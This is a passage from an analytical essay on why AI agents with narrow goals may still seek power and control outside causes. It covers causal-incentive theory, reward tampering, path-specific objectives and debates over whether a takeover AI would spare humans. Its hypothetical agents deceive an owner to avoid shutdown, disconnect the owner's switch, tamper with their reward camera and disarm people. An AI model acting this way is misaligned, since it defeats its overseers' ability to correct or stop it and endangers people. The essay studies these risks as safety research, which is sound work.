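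They calculated both agents' POWER in every state and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this with agents that could pass through each other, and again with agents that could not occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
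| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, where the agents could share a cell, the correlation was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2, so the goals had to overlap somewhat to cancel out the conflict.

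Physical obstruction had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a shared interest in keeping apart, which slightly weakened their conflict. Far-sighted agents conflicted more because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A had the most POWER in exactly the states where it could do this. Harris and Suo report that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9, though they don't show the data.

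These results are weaker evidence about localized goals than they seem, because each agent's goal in effect covers the other's location as well as its own. The experimenters drew a separate reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so A's moves change the rewards H can reach even if A never blocks H. If each agent cared only about its own cell, the two would come into conflict only by blocking each other. If they could also pass through each other, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation would be zero.

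H also can't respond to A, because H's behaviour is frozen before A starts learning, much as if the neighbour were part of the yard. H can't learn to stay out of the corridor, offer A something in exchange for being let out, or block A's way in return.

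## Controlling the outside causes that a target region depends on

Agent A's reward in the maze depended on H's position, so A gained by controlling where H could go, without taking anything from H. A localized goal can give an agent this kind of reason to act far from its target region, even when it has no use for more resources. Suppose the caretaker's shed is full and another log would add nothing. An old dam stands in the hills above the town, and if it bursts, the flood will destroy the building. The caretaker has a reason to inspect the dam, repair it, and stop anyone else from opening the gates, even though it doesn't want the dam's concrete or water.

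Regions in the regional model can't affect one another in this way, so we need a different model to trace how outside causes affect the target region.

### The path criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this purpose. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and nodes for whatever else matters in the situation. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

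The diagram shows only which nodes affect which. A full model also has a function for each node that determines the node's value from the values of the nodes pointing to it and a random term. The decision node, however, has no function until the agent chooses a policy.

Let $X$ be a variable, such as the state of the dam, and let $d$ be a decision the agent could have made instead of its actual one. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the actual decision kept its effects on everything that doesn't depend on $X$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ makes a difference:

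$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid I] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid I],$$

where $I$ is what the agent observes before deciding. In other words, if the agent could choose its influence on $X$ separately from its influence on everything else, the choice would matter.

Checking this definition takes the full model, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the diagram.

**Path criterion.** *A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node.*

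One half of the proof shows that the path is necessary. If no path runs from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path runs from $X$ to utility, then changing $X$ doesn't affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal. The other half shows how to build a model with the incentive for any diagram that has such a path. In this model, the agent chooses between 0 and 1, and every variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and utility would be 0.

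The restriction to one decision is less severe than it sounds, because choosing a whole policy in advance can count as a single decision.

Consider a program whose final goal is that one number stored on a server survives the year. Its diagram is a chain:

$$\text{decision} \to \text{power supply} \to \text{server} \to \text{stored value}$$

The stored value is the utility node, equal to 1 if the number survives and 0 if not. The power supply and the server both lie on the path, so the diagram admits an incentive to control each of them. Suppose the power supply lasts the year with probability 0.99 if the program does nothing and 0.999 if it pays for maintenance, and the number survives if and only if the power supply lasts. The program's best choice is to pay, which gives an expected utility of 0.999. If the power supply alone behaved as though the program had done nothing, expected utility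 would be 0.99. These values differ, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on the power supply.

The power supply depends on a substation, the substation on a gas plant, and the gas plant on a pipeline and the people who run it. Each of these joins the path if the program can influence it, no matter how far it is from the target region, which is still a few transistors wide.

### What "admits" leaves open

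A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it, but the actual model may not. Suppose the server has a battery that outlasts any power cut. We could draw the same arrows, but the power supply would not affect the number, so the program would have no reason to maintain the supply. The absence of a path is more informative because it rules out the incentive in every model with that diagram.

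The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Maintenance was worth 0.009 in the example, and the diagram would look the same if it were worth 0.9 or a billionth. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. A path in the diagram doesn't show what the agent will do to the variable either. For example, the program might grease the power station's turbines or lock the engineers out.

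Side effects don't count as incentives. If the program's backup generator fills the neighbours' flat with fumes, every optimal policy may poison them, but the program has no incentive to control their health because the diagram has no path from their health to the stored value. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The program therefore doesn't intend to poison the neighbours.

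Some variables matter to the agent even though it cannot influence them. Storms cut the power, so the program would gain if it could choose the weather. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control. They distinguish it from an instrumental control incentive because the causal diagram has no arrow from the decision to the weather. If the program gained access to aircraft that could seed clouds, the diagram would need that arrow, and the program could then have the incentive. A more capable agent can therefore have incentives over more of the world without any change in its goal. As Everitt and colleagues point out, relationships that change in this way are hard to express in causal diagrams. A diagram drawn for a weak system can thus rule out an incentive that a stronger one would have.

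### Protecting one object for a century

To see how large these incentives can be, suppose the caretaker wants its building to be standing in 100 years. If the chance that something destroys the building is $h$ in each year, and the years are independent, the building survives with probability

$$(1-h)^{100}.$$

With a yearly hazard of 0.01, this is about 0.37. Cutting the hazard to 0.001 raises it to about 0.90.

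| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Gain from the last cut | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.366 | | about 100 years |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.539 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.085 | about 10,000 years |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.009 | about 100,000 years |

Each further tenfold cut is worth much less than the one before to a caretaker that cares only about the century, but ten times as much as the one before to a caretaker that values every additional year equally. This difference comes only from their goals, since the building, the threats and the arrows in the diagram are the same for both.

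How far from the building the caretaker has to act depends on where the hazard comes from. Suppose 0.006 of the original 0.01 comes from the building itself, through bad wiring and a rotten roof, 0.003 comes from the dam, and 0.001 comes from things farther away, such as a war. (We can add rates this low.) Perfect maintenance indoors leaves a hazard of 0.004 and a survival chance of 0.67. The caretaker can't improve on that without dealing with the dam. Making the dam safe as well raises the survival chance to 0.90, and all the remaining hazard comes from farther away.

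So an agent that looks after its target region well doesn't become less interested in the outside. At first, 40 per cent of the hazard came from outside the building. After the caretaker fixed the wiring and the roof, all of the remaining hazard came from outside.

The caretaker cares only about the building, so it should stop when the resources needed for the next measure would do more for the building if used another way. It ignores harm to the people living below the dam, but it does consider their resistance, because the hazard would rise if trying to seize the dam gave the town a reason to burn the building down.

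### When a wall is enough

The caretaker could also leave the dam alone and build a flood wall. The wall would reduce the dam's effect on the building, and a perfect wall would eliminate it. The caretaker could then still reach the dam but would have no reason to control it.

Whether a wall is enough protection against people depends on how hard defending is compared with attacking. Suppose the caretaker has 500 units of resources, outsiders can put $A$ units into an attack, and stopping the attack takes $kA$ units.

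- If $k = 0.1$, it can stop an attack of up to 5,000 units. Outsiders with 1,000 units are no danger, and it can ignore them once it has spent 100 units on its walls.
- If $k = 10$, it can stop an attack of only 50 units. It can't make itself safe against outsiders with 1,000 units by defending the building, so it has a reason to disarm them, watch them, or take their resources before they can use them.

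The second agent has the same goal as the first, and may have no use for anything the outsiders own. Even the first agent should watch for outsiders who might one day have more than 5,000 units.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to space. If defence is easier than attack over interstellar distances, each star system could govern itself without much fear of conquest. But some acts might defeat any local defence, such as triggering false vacuum decay, a speculative physical process that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If a rogue civilization managed to trigger it, nobody would be left to punish the offender.

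The essay concludes that policing would have to be in place before anyone acted. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would keep overwhelming power in any colony the probe founded and block a short list of acts. To do this, it might have to monitor every large industrial facility in the system. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted so far apart that nothing in one could affect another, at least as far as vacuum decay is concerned.

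The proposal is meant to protect a whole civilization, and it would also prevent astronomical suffering, which an agent with a localized goal might not care about. But an agent that wanted to protect a single building forever would face the same problem. Even if no army could threaten the building, the agent would still need to know what physicists in other star systems were doing. Small risks add up across many places. If the risk in each of 1,000 places is one in a million per year, the total risk is about one in 1,000 per year. This matters only if such a weapon is physically possible, which nobody knows.

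### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent can also act outside its target region to check whether it has already succeeded. Nick Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them in case it had made a mistake, then test the scales, then test whatever it used to test the scales.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the number is wrong, and a recount finds an existing error nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. After one clean recount the chance of an error is about 0.1 per cent, and after two it is about 0.01 per cent. If the agent can always correct an error it finds, the next recount raises its chance of success by nine-tenths of the remaining chance of an error. That gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an agent with nothing else to do will keep recounting.

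If the agent keeps recounting with the same eyes and scales, its checks soon stop being independent, because a faulty scale gives the same wrong answer every time. To remove more doubt, the agent needs a different instrument, a better laboratory, or protection against tampering with its memory. Verification can therefore take unlimited resources, even though the target region is a small heap of wire.

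Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of information if observing it before deciding would let the agent achieve higher expected utility. The reading on the scales has this value only if some possible reading would lead the agent to choose a better action. If the workshop were locked and the agent could no longer add or remove a paperclip, it would have no reason to check the scales.

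The example also works only if checking has no downside. If each recount had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a paperclip beyond repair, the agent would stop after four clean recounts, because a fifth would be slightly more likely to ruin the result than to improve it. Whether a real agent behaves like Bostrom's therefore depends on very small downsides to checking, which models can easily omit even though they are hard to avoid in practice.

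### A target region the size of a reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning system might conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself, which would be about as small as a target region can be.

The thought experiment sets aside the difficulty of measuring how good the world is by assuming a magic box that displays this as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect the number.

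Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, but the agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper. This rules out the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. The designers may have meant the reward as a message about the world, but according to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the message was what mattered.

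An agent that puts a piece of paper in front of a camera becomes dangerous when it tries to protect the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of the argument for general readers, explains that the agent would want the camera to see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, so the agent would compete with us for every usable joule on Earth, for the same reason as the agent guarding Arbital's button.

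The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent can think of the camera hypothesis. Michael Cohen, quoted in University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, argues that if people can think of it, a very advanced agent can too.
- It has no strong built-in conviction that the box hypothesis is true.
- It is willing to run the experiment, because it can do so without risking much reward.
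- It is physically able to interfere with its own feedback.
- It plans over a long future, so that protecting the camera is worth the effort.
- It can gain enough power to win a contest with people over energy.

Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might break one of these assumptions, such as myopic agents, which care only about reward in the near future, and agents that imitate people. They have concerns about each. The argument that the result would be catastrophic also depends heavily on the last assumption, because an agent that taped a number to its camera and then lost a fight with its operators would be only a nuisance.

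The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises a different reply. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward. Training changes the system so that it does more of what earned reward, and it could end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with reward in training, such as tidy rooms or finished tasks. Such a system might correctly predict that taping a number over its camera would bring a high reward and still not do it, because doing so wouldn't serve its goal. Similarly, a person can believe that heroin would feel better than anything they have known and still refuse it.

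This reply is a strong objection to the claim that reward training *must* produce an agent that guards its camera. It doesn't answer the argument about agents that do choose their actions by predicting reward, which is how Cohen defines reinforcement learning in the interview. It also doesn't remove the incentive to control outside causes. If training gave the system a final goal of keeping one room tidy for as long as possible, its decisions could affect the room through the building, the power supply and the people with keys. The target region would be the room instead of the camera, and the agent would have much the same reasons to protect it. The incentive disappears only if the system has no lasting goal of this kind, or if its goal doesn't count effects that reach the target region through outside causes.

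### Limiting which effects count

Writing a utility function that doesn't mention people isn't enough to make an agent leave them alone. The caretaker's $u(b)$ doesn't mention them, but the path through the dam remains. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the general point that an agent can still use a variable left out of its reward to change the variables the reward does depend on.

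Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few of us would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have, so a reward for the "right" beliefs is not a good solution. Instead, they try to remove the agent's reason to influence users' beliefs in either direction.

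The method changes how the agent scores its actions. Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the world, $a$ an action under consideration, and $\bar a$ a default action, such as doing nothing. The usual score is the expected utility of $a$ with all its consequences. The path-specific score is

$$E\big[U_{a,\, Z_{\bar a}}\big],$$

the expected utility if the agent does $a$ but $Z$ turns out as it would have under $\bar a$. The agent gets credit for effects that reach its target by other paths and none for effects that pass through $Z$. In the diagram for this modified objective, no path runs from the decision to $Z$, so by the path criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

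In the earlier example, a program's goal is to preserve one number on a server. The server's owner will switch it off with probability 0.2, and separately the power supply will fail with probability 0.1. The program can either maintain the power supply, which prevents failure, or deceive the owner, who will then certainly leave the server on, but not both. The designer declares the owner's choice delicate and takes "do nothing" as the default.

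| Option | Chance that the number survives | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ | 0.72 |
| Maintain the power supply | $0.8 \times 1 = 0.80$ | 0.80 |
| Deceive the owner | $1 \times 0.9 = 0.90$ | 0.72 |

An ordinary agent deceives the owner. A path-specific agent scores deception as though the owner would still switch the server off one time in five, finds it no better than doing nothing, and maintains the power supply instead. Its final goal still concerns the same stored number. The designer removed the incentive to deceive by limiting which effects count, after keeping the target region small had failed to remove it.

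Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a small problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as though the person were still there, so it assigns that route no value and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

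The last detail shows how this differs from penalizing side effects. The path-specific agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path and won't pull them out of the water, because it has no reason to influence the person's position, either as a means or as an end.

### What the designer has to know

Farquhar and colleagues' method requires a designer to know a good deal about the world. The designer needs a causal diagram, which means deciding how to divide reality into variables and which ones affect which. Someone must also judge what is delicate, which they describe as a complicated ethical decision. The agent's training must use an estimate of how the delicate part would have turned out under the default.

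They suggest three ways to get that estimate: simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes over time, or freezing it at its current state. The first is the most principled and requires the most knowledge. Experiments alone can't identify the quantities involved, except for effects one step ahead, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Even the current state of something like a person's beliefs may be hard to observe.

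The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. A puzzle box, for example, opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. In a second experiment, simulated recommender systems chose articles for users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Ordinary systems shifted the users' tastes a long way. Path-specific systems caused less drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they didn't eliminate it, since even random recommendations changed what users liked. A system with no incentive to radicalize users may still do so if the content they find most interesting is also radicalizing.

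A mistake about the diagram can bring the original problem back. Suppose the program in the server example can also disconnect the owner's switch. The owner still decides to turn the server off one time in five, as under the default, but the decision no longer has an effect. The number now survives unless the power supply fails, so the path-specific score is 0.90, the highest available. To prevent this, the designer must also declare the switch delicate, along with the wiring behind it and anything else that could come between the owner's choice and the server.

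Declaring the whole outside world delicate would remove any reason for the caretaker to tamper with the dam or the neighbours, but it would also stop the caretaker from ordering fuel. An order works by changing what a supplier does, and the supplier is outside too. The caretaker would score every order as though no truck would come, so it would never place one. A designer who wants a warm building therefore has to decide, route by route, which parts of the outside the caretaker may use.

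## Limits on the incentive: satiable goals, deadlines and concern for the outside

A designer could change the caretaker's goal instead of deciding, route by route, which parts of the outside it may use. The caretaker has less reason to take the neighbours' firewood if its goal can be fully satisfied, has a deadline, or includes a little concern for the neighbours. How much less depends on details that are easy to overlook.

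### Goals that can be fully met

Suppose the caretaker only wants the lobby at 20 degrees by nine this morning, and its own boiler and fuel are certain to achieve this. Outside resources then can't improve the result, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. Theorem 1 still allows the caretaker to take the neighbour's log, but it has no reason to.

The word "certain" matters a lot here. Suppose a program's final goal is that a particular number appears on the lobby screen on 31 December. Its utility is 1 if the number appears and 0 if it doesn't, so the goal is satiable and its target region is a single screen. The program can store backups of the number, each of which fails independently with probability 0.1. One working backup is enough, so with $n$ backups the program succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^n$.

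| Backups | Chance of success | Gain from the last backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

Going from two backups to four raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point, so a modest penalty outweighs it. The program stops at two backups if each one lowers its utility by 0.01, and at three if each one lowers it by 0.001. If backups don't lower its utility at all, it never stops, because each one still adds something to the chance of success. Any limit therefore has to come from effort, resistance or the program's other uses for the resources.

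The backups also have to be independent, which can give the program a reason to spread out. Suppose each building has a 1 per cent chance of burning down with everything in it. Four backups in one building then give a success rate just under 0.99, and adding more there can't raise it above 0.99. Splitting the four between two buildings raises it to about 0.9996, a gain around a hundred times what a fifth backup in the first building would add.

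Suppose instead that the program's goal is to keep the number on the screen for as many years as possible. The target region is the same size, but the gains from reducing the risk no longer shrink as the risk falls, just as they didn't for the caretaker that valued every additional year equally. If a fixed penalty for each cut in the risk stops the first program, the same penalty won't stop this one.

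### Agents that settle for good enough

A designer might instead change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 0.99 chance of success. The screen program would already meet that threshold with two backups.

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, including one with a thousand backups on stolen machines. It needs some further rule for choosing among acceptable plans. If it picks at random from ten, and eight of them involve acquiring resources, it will acquire resources 80 per cent of the time. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly concludes that many decision-making rules tend to produce power-seeking, not only the rule of choosing the best plan. This conclusion describes what tends to happen across many possible goals, and a satisficer that picked the plan using the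 fewest resources would behave much better.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different problem in a 2024 essay for MIRI, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which is that a satisficing AI may not keep satisficing. Building a machine that maximizes is one way to get a good enough result, and the satisficing rule doesn't exclude it, so the AI might build a maximizing successor or rewrite itself as a maximizer.

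He also doubts that training would produce a satiable goal. He argues that a utility function covering the agent's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred wants, at least one of them can probably always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy. For example, if each want had an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be over 99 per cent.

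That calculation depends heavily on the wants being independent, yet the same training process shapes all of them. Yudkowsky's commercial argument doesn't need that assumption. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This forecast about developers suggests that one satiable agent offers little protection if its makers keep going until they have an ambitious one. It doesn't show that the satiable agent itself would be dangerous.

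### Deadlines

A deadline limits how far away an agent can look for help. If a resource is at distance $d$, a request takes at least $d/c$ to reach it, where $c$ is the speed of light, and the resource takes at least as long to come back. With time $T$ remaining, the agent can fetch it only if

$$2d \leq cT.$$

Anything farther away than half the distance light travels before the deadline is therefore useless, unless it is already on its way, as sunlight is.

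Even a short deadline can leave a lot of mass within reach. *On Eating the Sun* gives the Sun's distance as 8 light-minutes and the distance to the next-nearest star, Proxima Centauri, as about 4.25 light-years. In principle, any deadline longer than 16 minutes leaves time to fetch something from the Sun, but a round trip to Proxima Centauri would take at least eight and a half years. Extending a deadline from one hour to eight years brings little extra mass within range, because the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of us.

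Ordinary transport is much slower. A caretaker with three hours to warm the lobby can phone a supplier immediately, but a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can't bring fuel from more than 180 kilometres away. Wood from forests on other continents would arrive too late, so the deadline removes the incentive to cut them down.

A short deadline may increase the incentive to take from the neighbour. Suppose the supplier can deliver cheap firewood tomorrow. A caretaker with a week to spare will wait for it and leave the neighbour's logs alone, but one that needs heat tonight has a reason to take them. The shorter the deadline, the more the agent has to rely on whatever is close by, regardless of who owns it.

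A goal that ends on 31 December also gives the agent no reason to care what happens in January, even though its actions can still have effects then. It might ruin the boiler by running it too hard in December, or leave a fire burning next door.

Impatience works like a soft deadline. An agent that values everything 10 per cent less for each month it has to wait loses 10 per cent of the value of its plans by pausing for a month to keep people safe. Redwood Research lists this as one reason a slight concern for people might fail to save them, but points out that impatience also makes an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal. If a takeover took two years, this agent would value it at only $0.9^{24}$, or about 8 per cent, of what an immediate takeover would be worth, so it should prefer an immediate deal worth 10 per cent. A very patient agent would reject that deal,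 but it would also lose little by pausing for a month to keep people safe.

### Diminishing returns

In the regional model, diminishing returns don't reduce an AI's incentive to take more resources, even though most people would do more for their first million dollars than for their tenth. The outcome of every plan is certain, so the agent only has to rank the plans. If we replace its total utility with the square root of that utility, three warm nights are still better than two and every optimal strategy remains optimal.

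Diminishing returns matter once there is risk. In the earlier two-region example, trading with the people in $h$ gave the agent a utility of 3, while seizing their energy gave it 4, or nothing if they retaliated. The agent seized the energy if the chance $p$ of retaliation was below 25 per cent. With the square root of those utilities, seizure is better only if

$$\sqrt{4}\,(1-p) > \sqrt{3}, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.134.$$

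The same caution can make the agent more aggressive if leaving people alone is the risky option. Suppose it will get 4 if its neighbours do nothing, but there is a 20 per cent chance that they will destroy everything it has made. Disarming them would use up 1 and leave it with 3 for certain. Without diminishing returns, the agent leaves them alone, since $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ is more than 3. With the square root, leaving them alone is worth $0.8 \times \sqrt{4} = 1.6$ and disarming them is worth $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so it disarms them.

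### Charging for effort

A more direct method is to subtract a penalty for effort, so that the agent maximizes $U - \lambda E$, where $E$ is the effort it uses and $\lambda$ is a number the designer picks. The backup example had no such penalty. Adding one with $\lambda = 0.001$ per backup makes the screen program stop at three backups.

$\lambda$ can be set by trial and error, since the agent does nothing if $\lambda$ is too high. Defining $E$ is harder. If $E$ counts only the electricity used by the program's own processor, the program can write a short script that rents a thousand other machines, and $E$ will not include their electricity. This is the same problem as a lazy AI building an industrious successor.

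Low-effort actions also aren't necessarily considerate. Suppose the caretaker needs two hours to cut a log from its own trees but only five minutes to lift one over the neighbour's fence. Increasing $\lambda$ makes stealing more attractive relative to cutting, until $\lambda$ is so high that the caretaker pursues neither log.

The designer could instead count everyone's effort towards the penalty, including that of hired machines and people. Unless the penalty covered only the effort that the caretaker's own choices add, the caretaker would then have a reason to interfere with the neighbour, as it does when its goal is to keep the woodpile unchanged.

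### Rules about the boundary

Some proposals try to make the edge of the target region matter to the agent. In a 2012 discussion of reduced-impact AI on the online forum LessWrong, one participant warned that an AI whose utility function doesn't include the rest of the universe has no incentive not to turn the rest of the universe into computers for optimizing its own region. Another proposed a formal version of the rule "don't trust any computation run outside your region". The AI would then gain nothing by building computers outside its region, because it would ignore their answers.

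The first participant thought this was still very dangerous. If the AI has no incentive to preserve anything beyond the boundary, its actions will probably destroy some of what is there by default. For example, the AI might build self-replicating nanorobots and a system to stop them from multiplying out of control inside its region, but nothing would stop them from multiplying elsewhere.

I find the reply convincing, and the rule also leaves other incentives in place.

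An AI that ignores the answers of outside computers can still want outside fuel, or control over the dam upstream. The rule blocks only one way the outside can affect the target region, and it doesn't address the damage the nanorobots do outside that region.

More recent boundary proposals limit what the system can do instead of what it trusts. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research organization Convergence Analysis, Mateusz asks designers to work out how large a system's effects can get and whether people can interrupt them in time, both inside and outside its domain. He wants stricter limits outside the domain, where people usually have less control, and a way to stop effects from spreading across the boundary.

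One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but its designers would try to keep it bad at persuading people and at copying itself to other computers. A person or a simple automated checker would review each experiment before it ran. Such an assistant might have good reason to want a bigger laboratory but no way to get one.

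Mateusz concedes that this works only where people understand the domain well enough to set the limits, so he excludes automated research on AI safety as a whole. The approach also requires that a system can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. He also cites the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, but this is weaker support because models have improved so much since. An assistant that can write any software its users need can probably also write software to get past its own restrictions.

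### The price of sparing the Earth

The remaining option is for the agent to care about the outside. Theorem 3 guarantees extraction only when the agent's gain exceeds the most it could lose in the region, so a slight concern could protect people if the gain from harming them were smaller still.

The gain looks slight, since the Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's essay compares leaving a gap for the Earth in a shell of solar collectors to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for \$77 of his \$170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to pay. In Yudkowsky's view, whether he paid would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to.

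This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system protects us by itself. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI that cared about us wouldn't need a large solar system to spare us. At about 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is likewise about an AI that is completely indifferent to us. He argues that such an AI would have a motive to kill us not only for the energy in the biosphere, but also because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever or protecting everything against what they build next. One commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

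Christiano's main objection in the same discussion is that complete indifference is the wrong case to study. If killing people gains an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, even a tiny preference about whether they live will outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about \$100 a year, and he notes that people would spend much more to preserve the environment, help aliens or respect gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and people are the civilization that made it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make us confident it wouldn't care at all.

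This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the hundred wants. He expects at least one of them to be insatiable, and Christiano expects at least one to favour people. Both could be right, and the outcome would then depend on how strongly the AI favours people compared with how much it would gain towards the insatiable want.

Yudkowsky disputes the idea that a rich enough mind will eventually spend something on us. If Arnault bought random things at \$77 each, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people are just one of the countless things an AI could spend resources on. Christiano points out that we made the AI and that it has dealt with us. This is a reason to think we are more than that, though we still wouldn't know what the AI would want for us.

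Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but it might then replace us with a version it prefers. He compares this to people who would preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer. As in the Bit Universe, an AI can value a region without leaving it alone. He also believes that making an AI care about us even slightly, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

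### What "slight" concern means

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "caring a little". Suppose an agent has total resources $N$, spends $y$ of them on people and the rest on itself, and has the utility function

$$U = (1-\varepsilon)\ln(N-y) + \varepsilon \ln y.$$

Its best choice is $y = \varepsilon N$, so it uses the same share of its resources on people however much it acquires. If sparing us takes a billionth of its resources, an $\varepsilon$ of a billionth is enough.

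An agent could instead place a fixed value on our survival. One reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. It would value eight billion people as much as 8 million stars. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing us, and it would if it lost fewer than 8 million stars by doing so. But if delaying meant losing a billionth of all the stars it could reach, the AI would spare us only if it could reach fewer than $8 \times 10^{15}$ stars, or about 80,000 galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and would kill everyone if it could reach more.

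Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", meaning that the agent values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He distinguishes it from "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent gives that harm much less weight than it should. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks nobody has given good reason to expect it to be this severe. The galaxy example shows that swamping needn't involve an absurdly low value for human life, since an AI that trades one star for a thousand people would be generous by the standards of most of these thought experiments. But swamping requires the AI's other returns to keep growing at the same rate across tens of thousands of galaxies.

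In notes it calls low-effort and very speculative, Redwood Research estimates perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It estimates around a 20 per cent chance that such a motivation would not be enough to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. Together, these estimates imply about a 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and is enough. Even then, the AIs might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, because preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving its inhabitants.

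These figures cover only deaths from expansion. The notes estimate that, counting all causes, a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, and thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. A whole society of AIs would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one of them could lose a large share of everything if its rivals didn't wait. Soares expects wars between AIs to be short, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead.

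Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, since people would fight back. Without a fight, sparing people would take a billionth of the AI's resources. In a fight, if killing them raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would reduce its expected gain by one per cent of everything it stood to win, or ten million times as much.

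## The dispute over what the model predicts about real agents

The estimates of how many people a takeover would kill start from AIs that have already taken over. Getting there from the fact that outside resources are useful takes several steps, and people who disagree about the regional model are often disagreeing about different steps. Four claims about an agent are easy to run together:

- Outside resources would help it achieve its goal.
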